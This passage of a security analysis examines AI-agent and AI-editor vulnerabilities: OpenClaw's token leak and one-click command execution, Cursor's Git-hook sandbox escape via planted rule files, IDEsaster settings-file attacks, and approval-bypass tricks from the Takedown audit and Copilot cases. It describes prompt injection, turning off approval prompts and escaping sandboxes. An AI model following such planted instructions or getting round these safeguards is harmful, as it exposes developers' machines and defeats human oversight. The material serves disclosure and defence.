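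Whether the attack worked also depended on the browser. Oasis Security (2026) found that in early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox let a website open such a connection without asking the user, while Safari blocked it.

By default, OpenClaw asked the user before running dangerous commands, and users could also confine commands to a container, a type of sandbox. But an administrator could change both settings through the gateway, and the stolen token carried administrator rights. The exploit by depthfirst's researcher turned off the approval prompts, told the gateway to run commands outside the container, and sent a command, so it didn't need a flaw in the sandbox. These safeguards can restrain an agent that makes a mistake or follows planted text, but they offer little protection against someone who logs in as the owner.

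The attack needed no prompt injection. In depthfirst's version, the exploit called the gateway's command function directly, without involving the language model. Ethiack's version ended with a request for the agent to run commands, but the request arrived after a valid login, through the channel the owner would use, so it would have counted as a legitimate instruction even for a model that perfectly separated instructions from data.

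OSV lists a CVSS score of 8.8, which takes into account that the victim must open the page. The CVE record at MITRE includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which rates the technical impact as total but the attack as not automatable.

### Hackian's search from outside

Ethiack's staff chose OpenClaw after seeing people on the social network X discuss badly configured installations. They set up their own copy and pointed Hackian, the company's AI pentester, at its web address. Branquinho (2026) reports in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* that the test began at 1:21 pm UTC on 26 January and that Hackian confirmed the flaw at 3:05 pm, about 1 hour and 40 minutes later.

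Hackian started with reconnaissance. Developers usually compress a web page's code before publishing it, which makes it hard to read. OpenClaw's control page came with a source map, which links the compressed code to the original so that developers can trace errors. Source maps often contain the original code as well, and Hackian wrote a script to extract it from this one. It then searched the code for terms used in the page's messages to the gateway. It found that the page communicated over a WebSocket and that the application was designed to run tools through that connection.

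Hackian then reported in its summary that the control page exposed its source maps and that the gateway accepted WebSocket connections from other sites. It suggested that an attacker might use these to take over a session or run commands without authorization.

Next, Hackian examined the code and the WebSocket traffic more closely for functions that did not require a login, and instead found a way to steal one. The control page accepted settings from its URL, including the gateway's address. When Hackian tried a link with a different address, the page immediately connected to that address and sent the stored login token.

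Hackian built a working demonstration, passed it to a separate validator called the Verifier, and reported the flaw once the Verifier had confirmed it. This kind of flaw suits automatic checking because a server the tester controls either receives the token or does not. That leaves much less room for the misreadings that produced false positives in the ARTEMIS trial.

### depthfirst's search through the source code

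depthfirst's system audited OpenClaw's code and found the leak by data-flow analysis, which follows a value from the point where it enters a program to the places where the program uses it. Here the value was the address in the link. One file read the address and saved it, a second started the connection, and a third attached the token.

The flaw is hard to find because none of the three files looks wrong. Programs often take settings from a link, connect when they start and send a token to log in. The system had to establish both that an outsider could control where the program connected and that the program would send a secret over that same connection. It reported that clicking a link could force a connection and leak the token.

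A depthfirst researcher then investigated the report. With the leak alone, the researcher could take over only gateways reachable from the internet, and their safeguards stayed on. The researcher went on to find the missing origin check, work out how to turn off the safeguards, and combine these with the leak into an exploit that ran a command on the victim's machine.

Hackian's black-box search and depthfirst's white-box search were more similar than those labels suggest. All three steps of the leak happen in the browser, so the code that Hackian recovered from the source map covered the same part of the program that depthfirst's system analysed. Hackian did not have the gateway's code, but it could test a running gateway and see at once what happened when it changed the address.

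### What the machines did and what people did

The two companies divide the credit differently:

| Task | Ethiack's account | depthfirst's account |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the token leak | Hackian | AI system |
| Confirming the leak | Hackian and its Verifier | Researcher |
| Finding the missing origin check | Hackian | Researcher |
| Building the attack on local installations | "We" | Researcher |
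| Turning off the safeguards | Not a step in the exploit | Researcher |

Ethiack's account is harder to interpret. Branquinho says early on that Hackian "fully autonomously" found a route from one click to remote code execution that works even against local installations. But the detailed description of the local attack reads "we found a way" to use the victim's browser as a bridge, and the timeline entry for 3:05 pm records only that Hackian confirmed the vulnerability.

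On the most cautious reading, Hackian found and confirmed the token theft in under two hours, and Ethiack's staff then extended the attack to local machines. The token theft is enough to take over a gateway exposed to the internet, and Hackian had already identified the missing origin check that the staff needed to extend the attack. Hackian therefore contributed more than depthfirst's system, even if people assembled the final exploit in both cases.

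Speed is harder to compare because depthfirst does not say how long its analysis or the researcher's work took. Neither company reports what its search cost or how many other possible flaws its system flagged in OpenClaw.

### The fix and its later additions

Ethiack reported the flaw three hours after Hackian confirmed it. The next day, at the maintainers' request, Ethiack's staff proposed a code change. The fix entered OpenClaw's main code on the evening of 28 January, a little over two days after the report. depthfirst also reported the flaw and learned that someone else had done so. NVD's official entry, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), links to both companies' posts.

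With the fix, the control page asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fixed release, version 2026.1.29, to 30 January. Ethiack's post is dated 29 January, so the public description may have appeared slightly before most users could install the fix.

Users could easily have misjudged whether they were affected. depthfirst lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as vulnerable, but OpenClaw's advisory includes every version before 2026.1.29. The advisory is the safer guide because OpenClaw's *Changelog* shows two more releases, 2026.1.24-2 and 2026.1.24-3, before the fixed version. The changelog's long entry for 2026.1.29 does not mention the flaw.

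The confirmation dialog interrupted only the second of the three steps, and it relied on users to recognise a wrong address. Later changes dealt with the other two. Version 2026.2.3 required users to supply credentials explicitly when they overrode the gateway's address, so that existing credentials would not go to the new server. By spring 2026, the control page also kept its token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address. This addresses the original mistake more directly than the dialog does, because a token tied to one gateway should not go to another even if the user clicks the wrong button.

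The first fix also did not add an origin check, which came in a separate code change titled *fix: harden control ui framing + ws origin*. The same change made the control page ignore a new gateway address when another site had embedded the page. Without that protection, an attacker could display the control page invisibly and trick the victim into clicking the confirmation button, an attack known as clickjacking.

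The gateway applied the new origin check only to connections that identified themselves as coming from the control page or OpenClaw's web chat. Other connections skipped the check, even if a malicious website had opened them.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes another way for a website to attack a local gateway. This attack targeted users who protected the gateway with a password, so it did not need to steal a token. The gateway did not limit wrong guesses from the same machine, so code on a malicious website could try hundreds of passwords per second through the victim's browser. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the attacker's code as a trusted device, because it also approved local devices without asking the user.

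The attack worked only if the password was guessable, although Oasis Security says that any website could take over an agent in this way. A long random token would have resisted the attack. OpenClaw's advisory, as reproduced by the security company Miggo, makes the same qualification. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours. Version 2026.2.25 extended the origin check to other direct connections from browsers, limited password guesses from the same machine, and stopped silently approving most browser-based clients.

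Gateways that received connections through a trusted proxy (an intermediary server that logs users in on the gateway's behalf) could still skip the origin check when a connection was marked as coming from a proxy. OSV records that version 2026.3.11 fixed this by checking the origin of every browser connection. OpenClaw thus needed three rounds of changes to apply the check everywhere, although the first two reports had both said it was missing.

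### What each method could have missed

Data-flow analysis is good at finding a secret that is sent to the wrong place, but it is less suited to finding a missing check, because there is no line of code to follow. To notice the missing origin check, a reviewer has to know that browsers leave it to the server to decide whether to accept a connection from another site. That rule comes from the design of the web, not from OpenClaw's code, which may be why depthfirst's researcher found the flaw and the system did not. A tester with a running gateway can find it more easily by opening a connection with another site listed as its origin and seeing whether the gateway accepts it.

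The attack on local installations also depended on how current browsers handled connections to the user's own machine, which no one could have determined by analyzing OpenClaw's code.

Hackian tested only one installation in one configuration. Ethiack's installation used a token, so there was probably no human-chosen password to guess and little reason to test the limit on guesses. Hackian would not have found the flaw that OpenClaw fixed in March on an installation without a trusted proxy.

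Hackian also benefited from the source map. Without it, Hackian would have had to work from compressed code, which takes longer to understand but still contains the names of the settings that a page reads from its link. Removing the source map would have done little to protect OpenClaw, since the project publishes its source code.

Later advisories show the same two mistakes in other parts of OpenClaw, so the fact that two independent searches found the same flaw did not mean that few others remained. Rapid7, a security company, describes a second missing origin check, in the local service that lets OpenClaw control a web browser. Until version 2026.2.14, a malicious website could use this service to open tabs or change stored cookies.

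Other advisories concern gateway addresses and credentials:

- Until version 2026.2.14, a tool available to the agent accepted a gateway address without sufficient restrictions, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026). Someone who could call the tool could make OpenClaw connect to a server of their choice.
- The macOS app put the gateway's token and password into the link that opened the control page, as GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) reports. The page then saved the token in the browser's storage.
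- The command-line setup could save a gateway address that it had discovered on its own, without asking the user to trust it, and so expose the gateway's credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) dates from the end of March.
- In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described a function that could send the gateway's credentials to an address supplied by the model. The address had to be on the same machine, which limited the danger.

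The July flaw closely resembles the original one, except that the model, rather than a link, supplies the address. A tester who treated the January finding as a pattern could have searched the rest of the code for other places where OpenClaw sends credentials to an address that someone else can choose. But some of the affected code may have been written after January, so Hackian and depthfirst's system might not have been able to find all of these flaws at the time.

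## Cursor and Git hooks: a flaw from features combined

The token leak in OpenClaw took place inside a single program, but CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in the AI editor Cursor, depended on how Cursor's agent used Git, which most developers use to record changes to their code. A stranger's project could lead the agent to run a Git command, and Git would then run the stranger's code. Cursor disclosed the flaw in February 2026 and fixed it in version 2.5. Novee, an Israeli security company, published its own account on 28 April.

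### Git hooks and bare repositories

A hook is a program that Git runs automatically at a certain point in its work. A team might use one to check code for errors each time a developer commits (records a set of changes). According to Git's documentation, hooks sit in a folder inside the repository's data, and each hook's file name determines when Git runs it. A hook called pre-commit runs just before Git records a commit, and one called post-checkout runs after a checkout, which replaces the files in the project folder with another version from the history.

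An ordinary Git repository contains working files and a hidden folder called .git, where Git keeps its data. A bare repository contains only that data. Servers usually store shared projects this way because nobody edits files there.

Copying hooks along with a project would be very dangerous, so Git leaves them out when a developer clones a repository (downloads its files and history). It also blocks attempts to record a folder named .git among a project's files, so an attacker can't add hooks that way.

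A nested bare repository gets around both protections. Its folder can have any name, so the outer repository treats its contents as ordinary files, and cloning copies them all, including the hooks. These hooks do nothing until someone runs Git inside that folder. Git then recognises the folder as a repository and uses its settings and hooks. Security researchers warned about this in 2022, and that year Git added a setting, off by default, to ignore such repositories unless the user names them explicitly.

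### Two accounts of the same flaw

The official CVE record, MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), includes Cursor's description of the flaw. Cursor had not properly protected a project's Git settings, so an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could write to them and add a hook. The sandbox limits what the agent can do directly, but the developer uses Git outside it, and Git would run the hook there the next time something triggered it. Docker warns of the same problem with build files and editor settings in its own sandbox.

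In Novee's account, the hook is already in the project when the developer downloads it. The Hacker News (2026) lists the steps:

1. The developer clones a public project that contains a nested bare repository with a harmful hook.
2. The developer opens the project in Cursor and asks the agent to explain the code.
3. The agent reads the project's rule file, which directs it to the nested repository and tells it to run a checkout there.
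4. Git performs the checkout and runs the hook.

(A strictly bare repository has no working files to check out, so the nested one presumably had settings that gave it a place to put them.)

The two accounts require different fixes. Preventing the agent from writing to Git's settings would stop it from adding a hook, but would not remove a hook that came with the project. To block Novee's version, Cursor could turn off hooks when the agent runs Git, make Git ignore nested repositories, or ask the developer first. The CVE record lists 2.5 as the fixed version but does not describe the change, so it is unclear which of these fixes Cursor made.

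It is also unclear how Novee's version escapes the sandbox. A program that Git starts normally has the same restrictions as Git, so if the agent ran the checkout inside a sandbox, the hook would have been confined too and the attacker would have gained much less. Novee's version therefore gives full control of the machine only if Cursor ran the agent's Git command without a sandbox.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013 · Cursor · Cursor* (2026), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, presents the two versions as alternative routes to the same result. That is probably the best reading, since both start with planted text that the model follows and end with Git running an attacker's program.

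Some coverage made the attack sound easier than it was. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* states that attackers could take over a computer just by having its owner clone a project. But cloning only copies the hook. The developer also had to open the project in Cursor and give the agent a task, and the model had to follow the rule file. Hackread, The Hacker News and CSO, a trade publication for security managers, give no figure for how often the model did so.

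### Which hook the agent triggered

CSO (2026) and Hackread report that the checkout triggered a pre-commit hook, as does HEAL Security's *Cursor AI Coding Agent Vulnerability Allow Attackers to Execute Code*, a repost of another site's report. But a checkout doesn't record a commit, so it shouldn't trigger a pre-commit hook. An older edition of Git's documentation describes a separate hook for checkouts that cannot affect their outcome.

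The Hacker News lists a post-checkout hook among the attack's steps, which is almost certainly correct. The same article quotes Novee researcher Assaf Levkovich calling it a pre-commit hook, so the press probably picked up the mistake from Novee. A pre-commit hook could have worked if the agent had made a commit, but none of these reports mentions one. Anyone who searches projects only for pre-commit hooks would miss this attack.

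### A score of 8.0 or 9.9

Cursor rated the flaw 8.0, which is high, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, rated it 9.9, which is critical. GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), an entry in another public database, shows the answers behind both scores. They differ on only two questions:

| | Cursor | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs beforehand | High | Low |
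| Exploitability | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Impact | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Score | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Both scorers judged that the attack crosses from one security zone into another, as an escape from a sandbox does. In that case, CVSS multiplies the sum of the two parts by 1.08 before rounding up:

- Cursor: 1.08 × (6.05 + 1.31) ≈ 7.95, which becomes 8.0
- NVD: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.11) ≈ 9.89, which becomes 9.9

(The CVE record lists 8.1 for the same answers that produce 8.0, which explains why some reports use that number.)

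The change history in CVEfeed's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) shows that the original entry on 13 February included Cursor's score and that NVD added its own on 18 February. This contradicts CSO's report that Cursor issued its lower score in response to NVD's rating, though Cursor may have contested that rating later.

Cursor's answers make sense for the attack it described, in which the attacker must first hijack an agent that has permission to change files. That is difficult and, in a sense, requires high privileges. The answers fit Novee's version poorly, because there the attacker needs only a public project and no privileges on the victim's machine, although the victim has to open the project and ask the agent for something. If the answers are changed to say that the attack needs no privileges but does need the victim to act, the formula gives 9.6 if the attack counts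 as easy and 8.3 if it counts as difficult. Much of the gap between the scores could therefore exist because the scorers pictured different attacks.

These scores don't measure how likely an attack is. In an assessment reproduced by GCVE, CISA rates the technical impact as total but records no known exploitation and says the attack can't be automated. CSO also found no sign of real attacks in April. In late October, an automated forecast in GCVE's entry put the chance of observed exploitation within 30 days at 0.7%.

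### Did an AI find it?

SiliconANGLE's *Novee launches with $51.5M to bring continuous AI offensive security to enterprises* (2026) describes Novee's plans to expand its platform. The company sells an AI pentester and also has a product for testing AI applications, but that does not mean that either one found the Cursor flaw.

No source shows that an AI pentester found the flaw. HEAL Security credits a research team under Levkovich that was studying how Cursor's agent handles outside input. Hackread credits Novee's researchers and adds that they worked with Cursor on the fix. The CVE record lists the method of discovery as unknown. The researchers may well have used AI, as most testers now do, but the case is not evidence that an AI pentester can find this kind of flaw.

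It is also slightly uncertain which person deserves credit for finding the flaw. Positive Technologies lists another name, Daniel Teixeira, at the top of its entry without explaining Teixeira's role. If Teixeira reported a related problem separately, that could explain why Cursor and Novee describe the flaw so differently, but this is a guess.

### Feature interaction, from telephones to agents

Levkovich attributes the flaw to "a feature interaction in Git". A feature interaction is behaviour that appears only when features operate together. The term comes from the telephone industry. In the 1980s, telephone companies were adding services such as call waiting and call forwarding to computer-controlled exchanges. Engineers at Bellcore, the research company shared by the American regional telephone companies, found that services that worked well separately could conflict.

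Suppose a phone customer has call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, and call forwarding, which sends calls to a colleague when the line is busy. A second call should then trigger both features, which handle it differently. Each feature's specification is clear, but neither covers what to do when the other is active.

Another standard example is closer to a security flaw. A parent blocks calls from the home telephone to a certain number. A child calls a friend whose telephone forwards all calls to that number, and the call goes through. The blocking feature allowed the call because it checked the number the child dialled, the forwarding feature redirected it as the friend had set up, and the exchange never checked the final destination.

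A developer could reasonably let Cursor's agent run a Git checkout without asking, because it is a routine command that changes files. In the nested repository, the checkout also started a program written by the attacker, but someone who judged the command by its text would still have approved it.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had a simpler interaction between two features, an allowlist of permitted tools and a mode that approved every action automatically. The Hacker News reports that the automatic mode ignored the allowlist in the settings file. Even if a project's owner had allowed only a few safe commands for an agent that handled public bug reports, text planted in a report could have made the agent run any command. A tester who tried the two features together would have seen the problem almost immediately. Google fixed the problem in version 0.39.1, which applies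 the allowlist in automatic mode too.

### How many combinations there are

Testers cannot try every combination of features in a large product. Take one with 40 features. Each can pair with 39 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

- pairs: 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780
- triples: 40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880
- groups of four: 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 ÷ 24 = 91,390

At ten minutes each, the pairs would take one tester 130 hours, the triples about 41 working weeks, and the groups of four more than seven working years.

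Combinatorial testing reduces the work by checking many combinations in each test. Three on/off features have eight configurations, but four are enough to cover every setting of every pair: one with all three features off, and three that each turn on a different pair. The reduction grows quickly with the number of features. For 40 on/off features, nine well-chosen configurations cover every setting of all 780 pairs.

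Covering pairs is worthwhile only if most failures involve few factors. Researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, examined this using reports of real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. If a medical pump failed only when the pressure was low and the volume was high, for example, that would count as two. The table shows the cumulative share of failures that involved no more than a given number of conditions:

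| Conditions, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. A tester who covers all combinations of up to three conditions should therefore trigger the great majority of the failures that ordinary users encounter in programs like these. The systems are few and old, and none contained a language model, but the pattern is plausible for other software too.

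### When an attacker picks the combination

The NIST figures describe failures that happened by accident. Suppose a failure needs five unrelated conditions, each of which holds in one session out of ten. All five will occur together by chance in one session out of 100,000, so the maker may reasonably fix something else first. But an attacker who controls all five conditions can cause the failure every time. An attacker needs only one failure, and a rare one that testers leave for last can be as useful as a common one.

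Novee's version of the Cursor flaw needed at least four conditions. The project had to contain a nested repository with a hook, the rule file had to direct the agent there, the model had to follow the rule file, and Cursor had to let the agent run Git. The attacker supplied the first two in a single download and could make the third more likely by rewording the rule file, while Cursor's design supplied the fourth.

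In the NIST data, failures that needed exactly four conditions made up only 2% of failures in the browser and 7% in the web server. A tester could therefore have reasonably tested only combinations of up to three conditions, but would have missed this attack.

Testing more combinations might not have helped, because a tester has to list the conditions in advance. A list of Cursor's features would probably include rule files, the terminal and the sandbox, but it would be unlikely to include a second repository disguised as ordinary files in the project, because that is not a feature of Cursor. The contents of a project and the wording of a planted instruction can also vary endlessly.

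The test would also need a way to recognise the failure. If a tester had placed a harmless hook in a nested repository and asked the agent to run a checkout there, the hook would have run as Git's documentation says it should, without an error message. The tester would have needed to decide beforehand that no program from the project may run without the developer's approval, and then watch for any that did. This check is easy to automate once someone has thought of the rule.

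That rule also suggests a shorter search. A tester can list the programs that the agent may run without asking and check whether each one ever runs code supplied by the project, instead of working through 91,390 groups of four features. Git does so through hooks, and many build tools and package installers do too. For 40 programs, the tester would need only 40 checks, mostly using public documentation. An AI pentester should be able to do this well, since language models are trained on a lot of documentation. It would still have to put the steps in the right order, which models in the PentestEval benchmark often failed to do.

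A code audit of Cursor alone would probably not have found the nested repository, because the code that runs hooks is part of Git. It could have found that the agent was able to write to Git's settings, as Cursor's description implies. A vulnerability scanner would not have found either problem until the flaw was added to its catalogue.

### Was Cursor at fault?

Novee says the cause was not a flaw in Cursor's "core product logic". This claim has some merit. Git ran the hook as designed, and would have done the same for a developer who typed the command by hand. Nothing in the published accounts points to a faulty calculation or a broken check in the code that runs Cursor's agent.

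Cursor's own entry in the CVE record, however, classifies the flaw as "Missing Authorization", the standard category for software that fails to check whether someone may perform an action. It also describes the Git settings as improperly protected. Cursor fixed the problem in its own software, without needing any changes from Git's developers.

The comparison with a developer who types the command is also weaker than it looks. Few people would download a stranger's project, move into an odd folder inside it and run a checkout there because a file told them to. Cursor might do this when asked to explain some code. Its developers chose to load rule files from projects and to let the agent run Git commands on its own. They had four years' warning about nested repositories, and could have used a Git setting to reduce the danger.

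Cursor could have limited the damage without knowing about nested repositories. No company can study the quirks of all the thousands of programs an agent may run, but Cursor could have assumed that any program working on a stranger's files might run the stranger's code, and kept such programs in a sandbox until the developer trusted the project. A sandbox that also covered every program Git started, and blocked writes to Git's settings, would have contained both versions of the attack. The drawback is that some legitimate hooks need the network or files elsewhere on the machine, and developers would have to approve those separately.

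Google took responsibility in a comparable case. Novee found that Gemini CLI, when it ran without a person present, automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. Companies use this mode to review proposed changes, so an outsider could supply settings that ran commands on the company's machine before the agent's sandbox started. The Hacker News reports a CVSS score of 10.0 for the flaw, the maximum. Google changed the tool so that someone has to mark the folder as trusted first, although it could have blamed the companies for using the tool on strangers' files.

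IDEsaster, a group of flaws that AI editors inherited from the editors they build on, also raises the question of blame. Which company wrote the faulty part matters little to the developer whose machine is at risk, but it affects what gets fixed. If Cursor's team had treated the Git hook flaw purely as a quirk of Git, they might have blocked Git hooks without looking for other problems.

A later flaw involved hooks that Cursor itself ran, without Git. According to NVD, Cursor before version 3.0.0 could read a project's Claude Code settings file and run the hooks defined there when the agent finished its turn, without the developer's specific approval. A malicious project could include the file, or the agent itself could create it.

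## Flaws that AI editors inherit from the editor beneath them

Cursor's developers built it by adding an agent to a copy of the code of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor. Programmers call such a separately maintained copy a fork. Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity are also forks of VS Code, while other products, such as Cline and Roo Code, run inside VS Code as extensions. In both cases, the agent works on top of features that Microsoft designed for human users.

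The products also share the older editor's trust rules. Datadog Security Labs explains that a workspace (the open project) or an extension can run programs in the background with the developer's privileges once the developer trusts it.

Two investigations in 2025 found different problems in this shared base. Ari Marzouk, a security researcher who now works at Microsoft, tested AI editors for six months and found the same pattern in products from many companies. AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding flaws in code, ran its analyser on VS Code and found a single defect, which other companies had copied along with the code.

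### Old features and new files

Marzouk published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), the usual term for a full-featured code editor. Marzouk had tested more than ten products, reported over 30 flaws and received 24 CVE numbers. The Hacker News divides the attacks into three steps:

1. Planted text steers the agent.
2. The agent takes an action that needs no approval, usually editing a file in the project.
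3. An old feature of the editor acts on that file.

In earlier attacks, the agent did the damage with its own tools or by changing its own configuration. Here the editor does it in the third step, so limits on the agent's commands do not apply. The Hacker News describes three versions:

| File the agent writes | What the editor does | Products with a CVE |
|---|---|---|
| A data file that refers to an attacker's server | Contacts the server and leaks a secret | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie |
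| The project's settings file | Runs a program named in the settings | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed |
| A workspace file, which can override project settings | Applies the new settings, which can run a program | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

The leak relies on how the editor checks JSON, a text format common in configuration files. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes what the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema to find mistakes in the file. A hijacked agent can read a password from one file and write it into another file's schema address, which points to the attacker's server. The editor then sends the password to that server when it requests the schema.

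Checking the agent's changes before accepting them may not prevent this. In Marzouk's tests, the leak happened even with previews and approval turned on, according to the Resilient Cyber podcast interview *Exploiting AI IDEs*. This is probably because the editor looks up the schema as soon as it displays the proposed file.

### A setting that names a program

VS Code can check PHP code for errors while a developer writes it. To do so, it runs a separate PHP program from a location specified in a setting. A team whose project needs an old version of PHP might reasonably put this setting in the project's settings file.

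Suppose a developer has trusted a project and asks the agent to summarise a document that contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, saves a harmful program in the project folder and edits the settings file to name this program as the PHP checker. When the editor next checks a PHP file, it runs the harmful program with the developer's privileges. The project doesn't have to use PHP, because the agent can create a PHP file itself.

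The agent has only written files in a folder where it is supposed to write them. It has not asked to run a command, so a command allowlist has nothing to block. Sandboxing the agent's commands does not help either, because the editor starts the program outside the sandbox.

Workspace Trust protects developers from harmful project settings only until they trust the project. They make that decision when they open the project, based on the files it contains then, but the agent changes the settings later. The Hacker News notes that the attack works without reopening the project.

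### What "100% vulnerable" means

Marzouk told The Hacker News that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". The products were not a random sample, however. The article calls them popular but does not explain how they were chosen, so the result is good evidence about the leading AI editors of 2025 but weaker evidence about smaller or newer ones.

The attacks also may not all have worked on every product. The article names Windsurf and Cline as affected but doesn't list either under any of the three versions, and it lists only ten of the 24 CVE numbers under them.

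The rate also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because the model still has to follow the planted text. The settings attacks also require an agent that can write files without approval, although this was the default for files inside the project.

Finally, the products are not independent. If ten editors contain the same VS Code feature, finding a problem with it in all ten is closer to one discovery than to ten. Marzouk's case is stronger because Marzouk found the same kind of flaw in Junie and Zed, which don't depend on VS Code's code. Junie runs in JetBrains editors, and Zed's developers wrote their own editor.

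CVE numbers are a poor way to compare the products. Cursor, Roo Code and Junie each received one for the schema leak, but Copilot and Kiro had the same leak and received none. Anthropic dealt with it by adding a security warning to Claude Code.

### A link in a commit message

In autumn 2025, AISLE's analyser found that a link in a commit message, the note that accompanies a recorded change, could run commands in VS Code. Exploiting the flaw required no agent or prompt injection. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability*, a developer who clicked the link saw no warning, and the commands ran with full terminal privileges. Commit messages come with a project's history, so a stranger could have written one.

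Fort gives no CVE number and does not explain why the link worked, but other research suggests a possible cause. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, notes that VS Code displays much of its interface from Markdown, a simple text format that can include links. One popular extension uses Markdown for pop-ups that show commit messages. VS Code also lets certain links run an editor command instead of opening a web page, so security depends heavily on which text the editor trusts to contain those links.

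Mondoo's *CVE-2026-12856* describes a flaw of this kind in the Java extension for VS Code. The extension trusted all the text in its documentation pop-ups, including text from the Java file, so the author of a malicious file could add a link that ran editor commands when someone clicked it. AISLE's flaw may have been similar.

AISLE reported the flaw to Microsoft and Cursor in 2025, and Cursor fixed it promptly. In 2026, the same flaw appeared in Antigravity, and Google also fixed it as soon as AISLE reported it. Microsoft fixed VS Code "somewhat later". Fort gives no dates for the fixes, but the wording implies that Cursor and Google, which had copied the code, fixed it before Microsoft, which wrote it.

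Fixing an inherited flaw in one fork of VS Code protects only that fork's users, and the next company to fork VS Code will copy the flaw too. A fix in VS Code itself reaches existing forks only when their makers bring in the newer code. Testers who find a flaw in one AI editor should therefore also check VS Code and its other forks.

### Finding a pattern and finding a defect

AISLE's analyser found that VS Code would run commands from a link in a stranger's commit message without asking the user. This was a mistake by Microsoft, whether or not the editor had an agent. Data-flow analysis, which depthfirst's system used on OpenClaw, can find such mistakes.

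The same tool would probably not have reported the PHP setting, because VS Code is designed to run the program that the settings name. The danger comes from feature interaction, when an agent that reads strangers' text can also change the settings. An analysis of the older editor alone would not include the agent.

Marzouk could find this flaw by asking which of the editor's features act on files that an agent can write. That question applies to any AI editor, whoever wrote its code. But the question would not have led Marzouk to the commit-message flaw, in which a person clicks a link and no agent writes anything.

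The effort involved is harder to compare. Marzouk's research took six months, but Fort does not report how long the analyser ran, how many false positives it produced or how much checking AISLE's staff did. Research like Marzouk's should be easier to automate now that the findings are public, since a program can test each known feature in a new editor.

Such a program could still have found many flaws in 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes further cases, some in Cursor and Antigravity, in which a sandboxed agent wrote a file that a trusted part of the editor later ran or loaded.

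### The Takedown audit

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, examined the agents themselves. It covered eight widely used agents, four of them VS Code extensions and four built into their own editors. The paper uses code names for the products because some vendors were still dealing with the reports.

The researchers first recorded the messages between each agent and its model and tracked which files and settings changed. They then studied the code, starting with the open-source agents and using what they learned to reverse-engineer the closed-source ones. Two agents ran partly on their vendors' servers, where the researchers could not inspect the code.

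They found 15 security issues, not counting behaviour that vendors considered intentional. By combining issues, they could run commands of their choice through five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine through four, all without the user's approval.

Several issues were ordinary bugs in the agents' safeguards. One agent approved a command line if the name of an allowed command appeared anywhere in it, even in a comment that the shell would ignore. That agent and two others overlooked line breaks, so a second command on a new line could pass the check along with the first.

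In another agent, the model decided whether an action needed approval and recorded its decision in the same reply that requested the action. Text planted by an attacker could therefore lead the model both to request a harmful command and to mark it as needing no approval.

Other issues came from the editor. In one agent, the makers of third-party extensions decided whether their tools needed approval. Lee and colleagues found that seven of the ten most-installed VS Code extensions offering such tools did not require it. One of the seven, from Microsoft, could search the web without approval, although the agent's own tool for fetching web pages always required it.

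Some of these weaknesses persisted. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. Six of the seven agents with their own file tools mishandled links that led outside the project, so an agent could appear to edit a project file while changing one elsewhere on the machine. Ten months later, the security company Wiz found a symbolic-link flaw that bypassed approval in six major coding assistants, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

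Checks on command text also kept failing. Slides for a talk at Black Hat (2026) list 26 ways to get a command past such checks in 16 products. In Gemini CLI, for example, the check recognised a harmless command to list files but missed a second command on the same line.

### Fixing one file at a time

At least four groups independently found the flaw that let GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval prompts through a settings file. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security blog, describes a report to Microsoft on 29 June 2025 and credits Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security with finding it in parallel. Lee and colleagues reported the same problem in an agent they don't name and learned that their report was a duplicate. The setting they name is Copilot's, so the agent is almost certainly Copilot.

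By the time Microsoft released its fix in August, Embrace The Red had pointed out other files that Copilot could misuse, including one that lists tasks for the editor to run. In September, Microsoft extended the protection to whole groups of files, which the agent now had to ask before editing. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) lists system folders, files outside the project and dotfiles (files and folders whose names begin with a dot, which often contain configuration).

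Some users had turned on automatic approval for everything without thinking about the consequences. In the same release, Microsoft renamed the setting, so that everyone who wanted it had to choose it again, and added a prominent warning.

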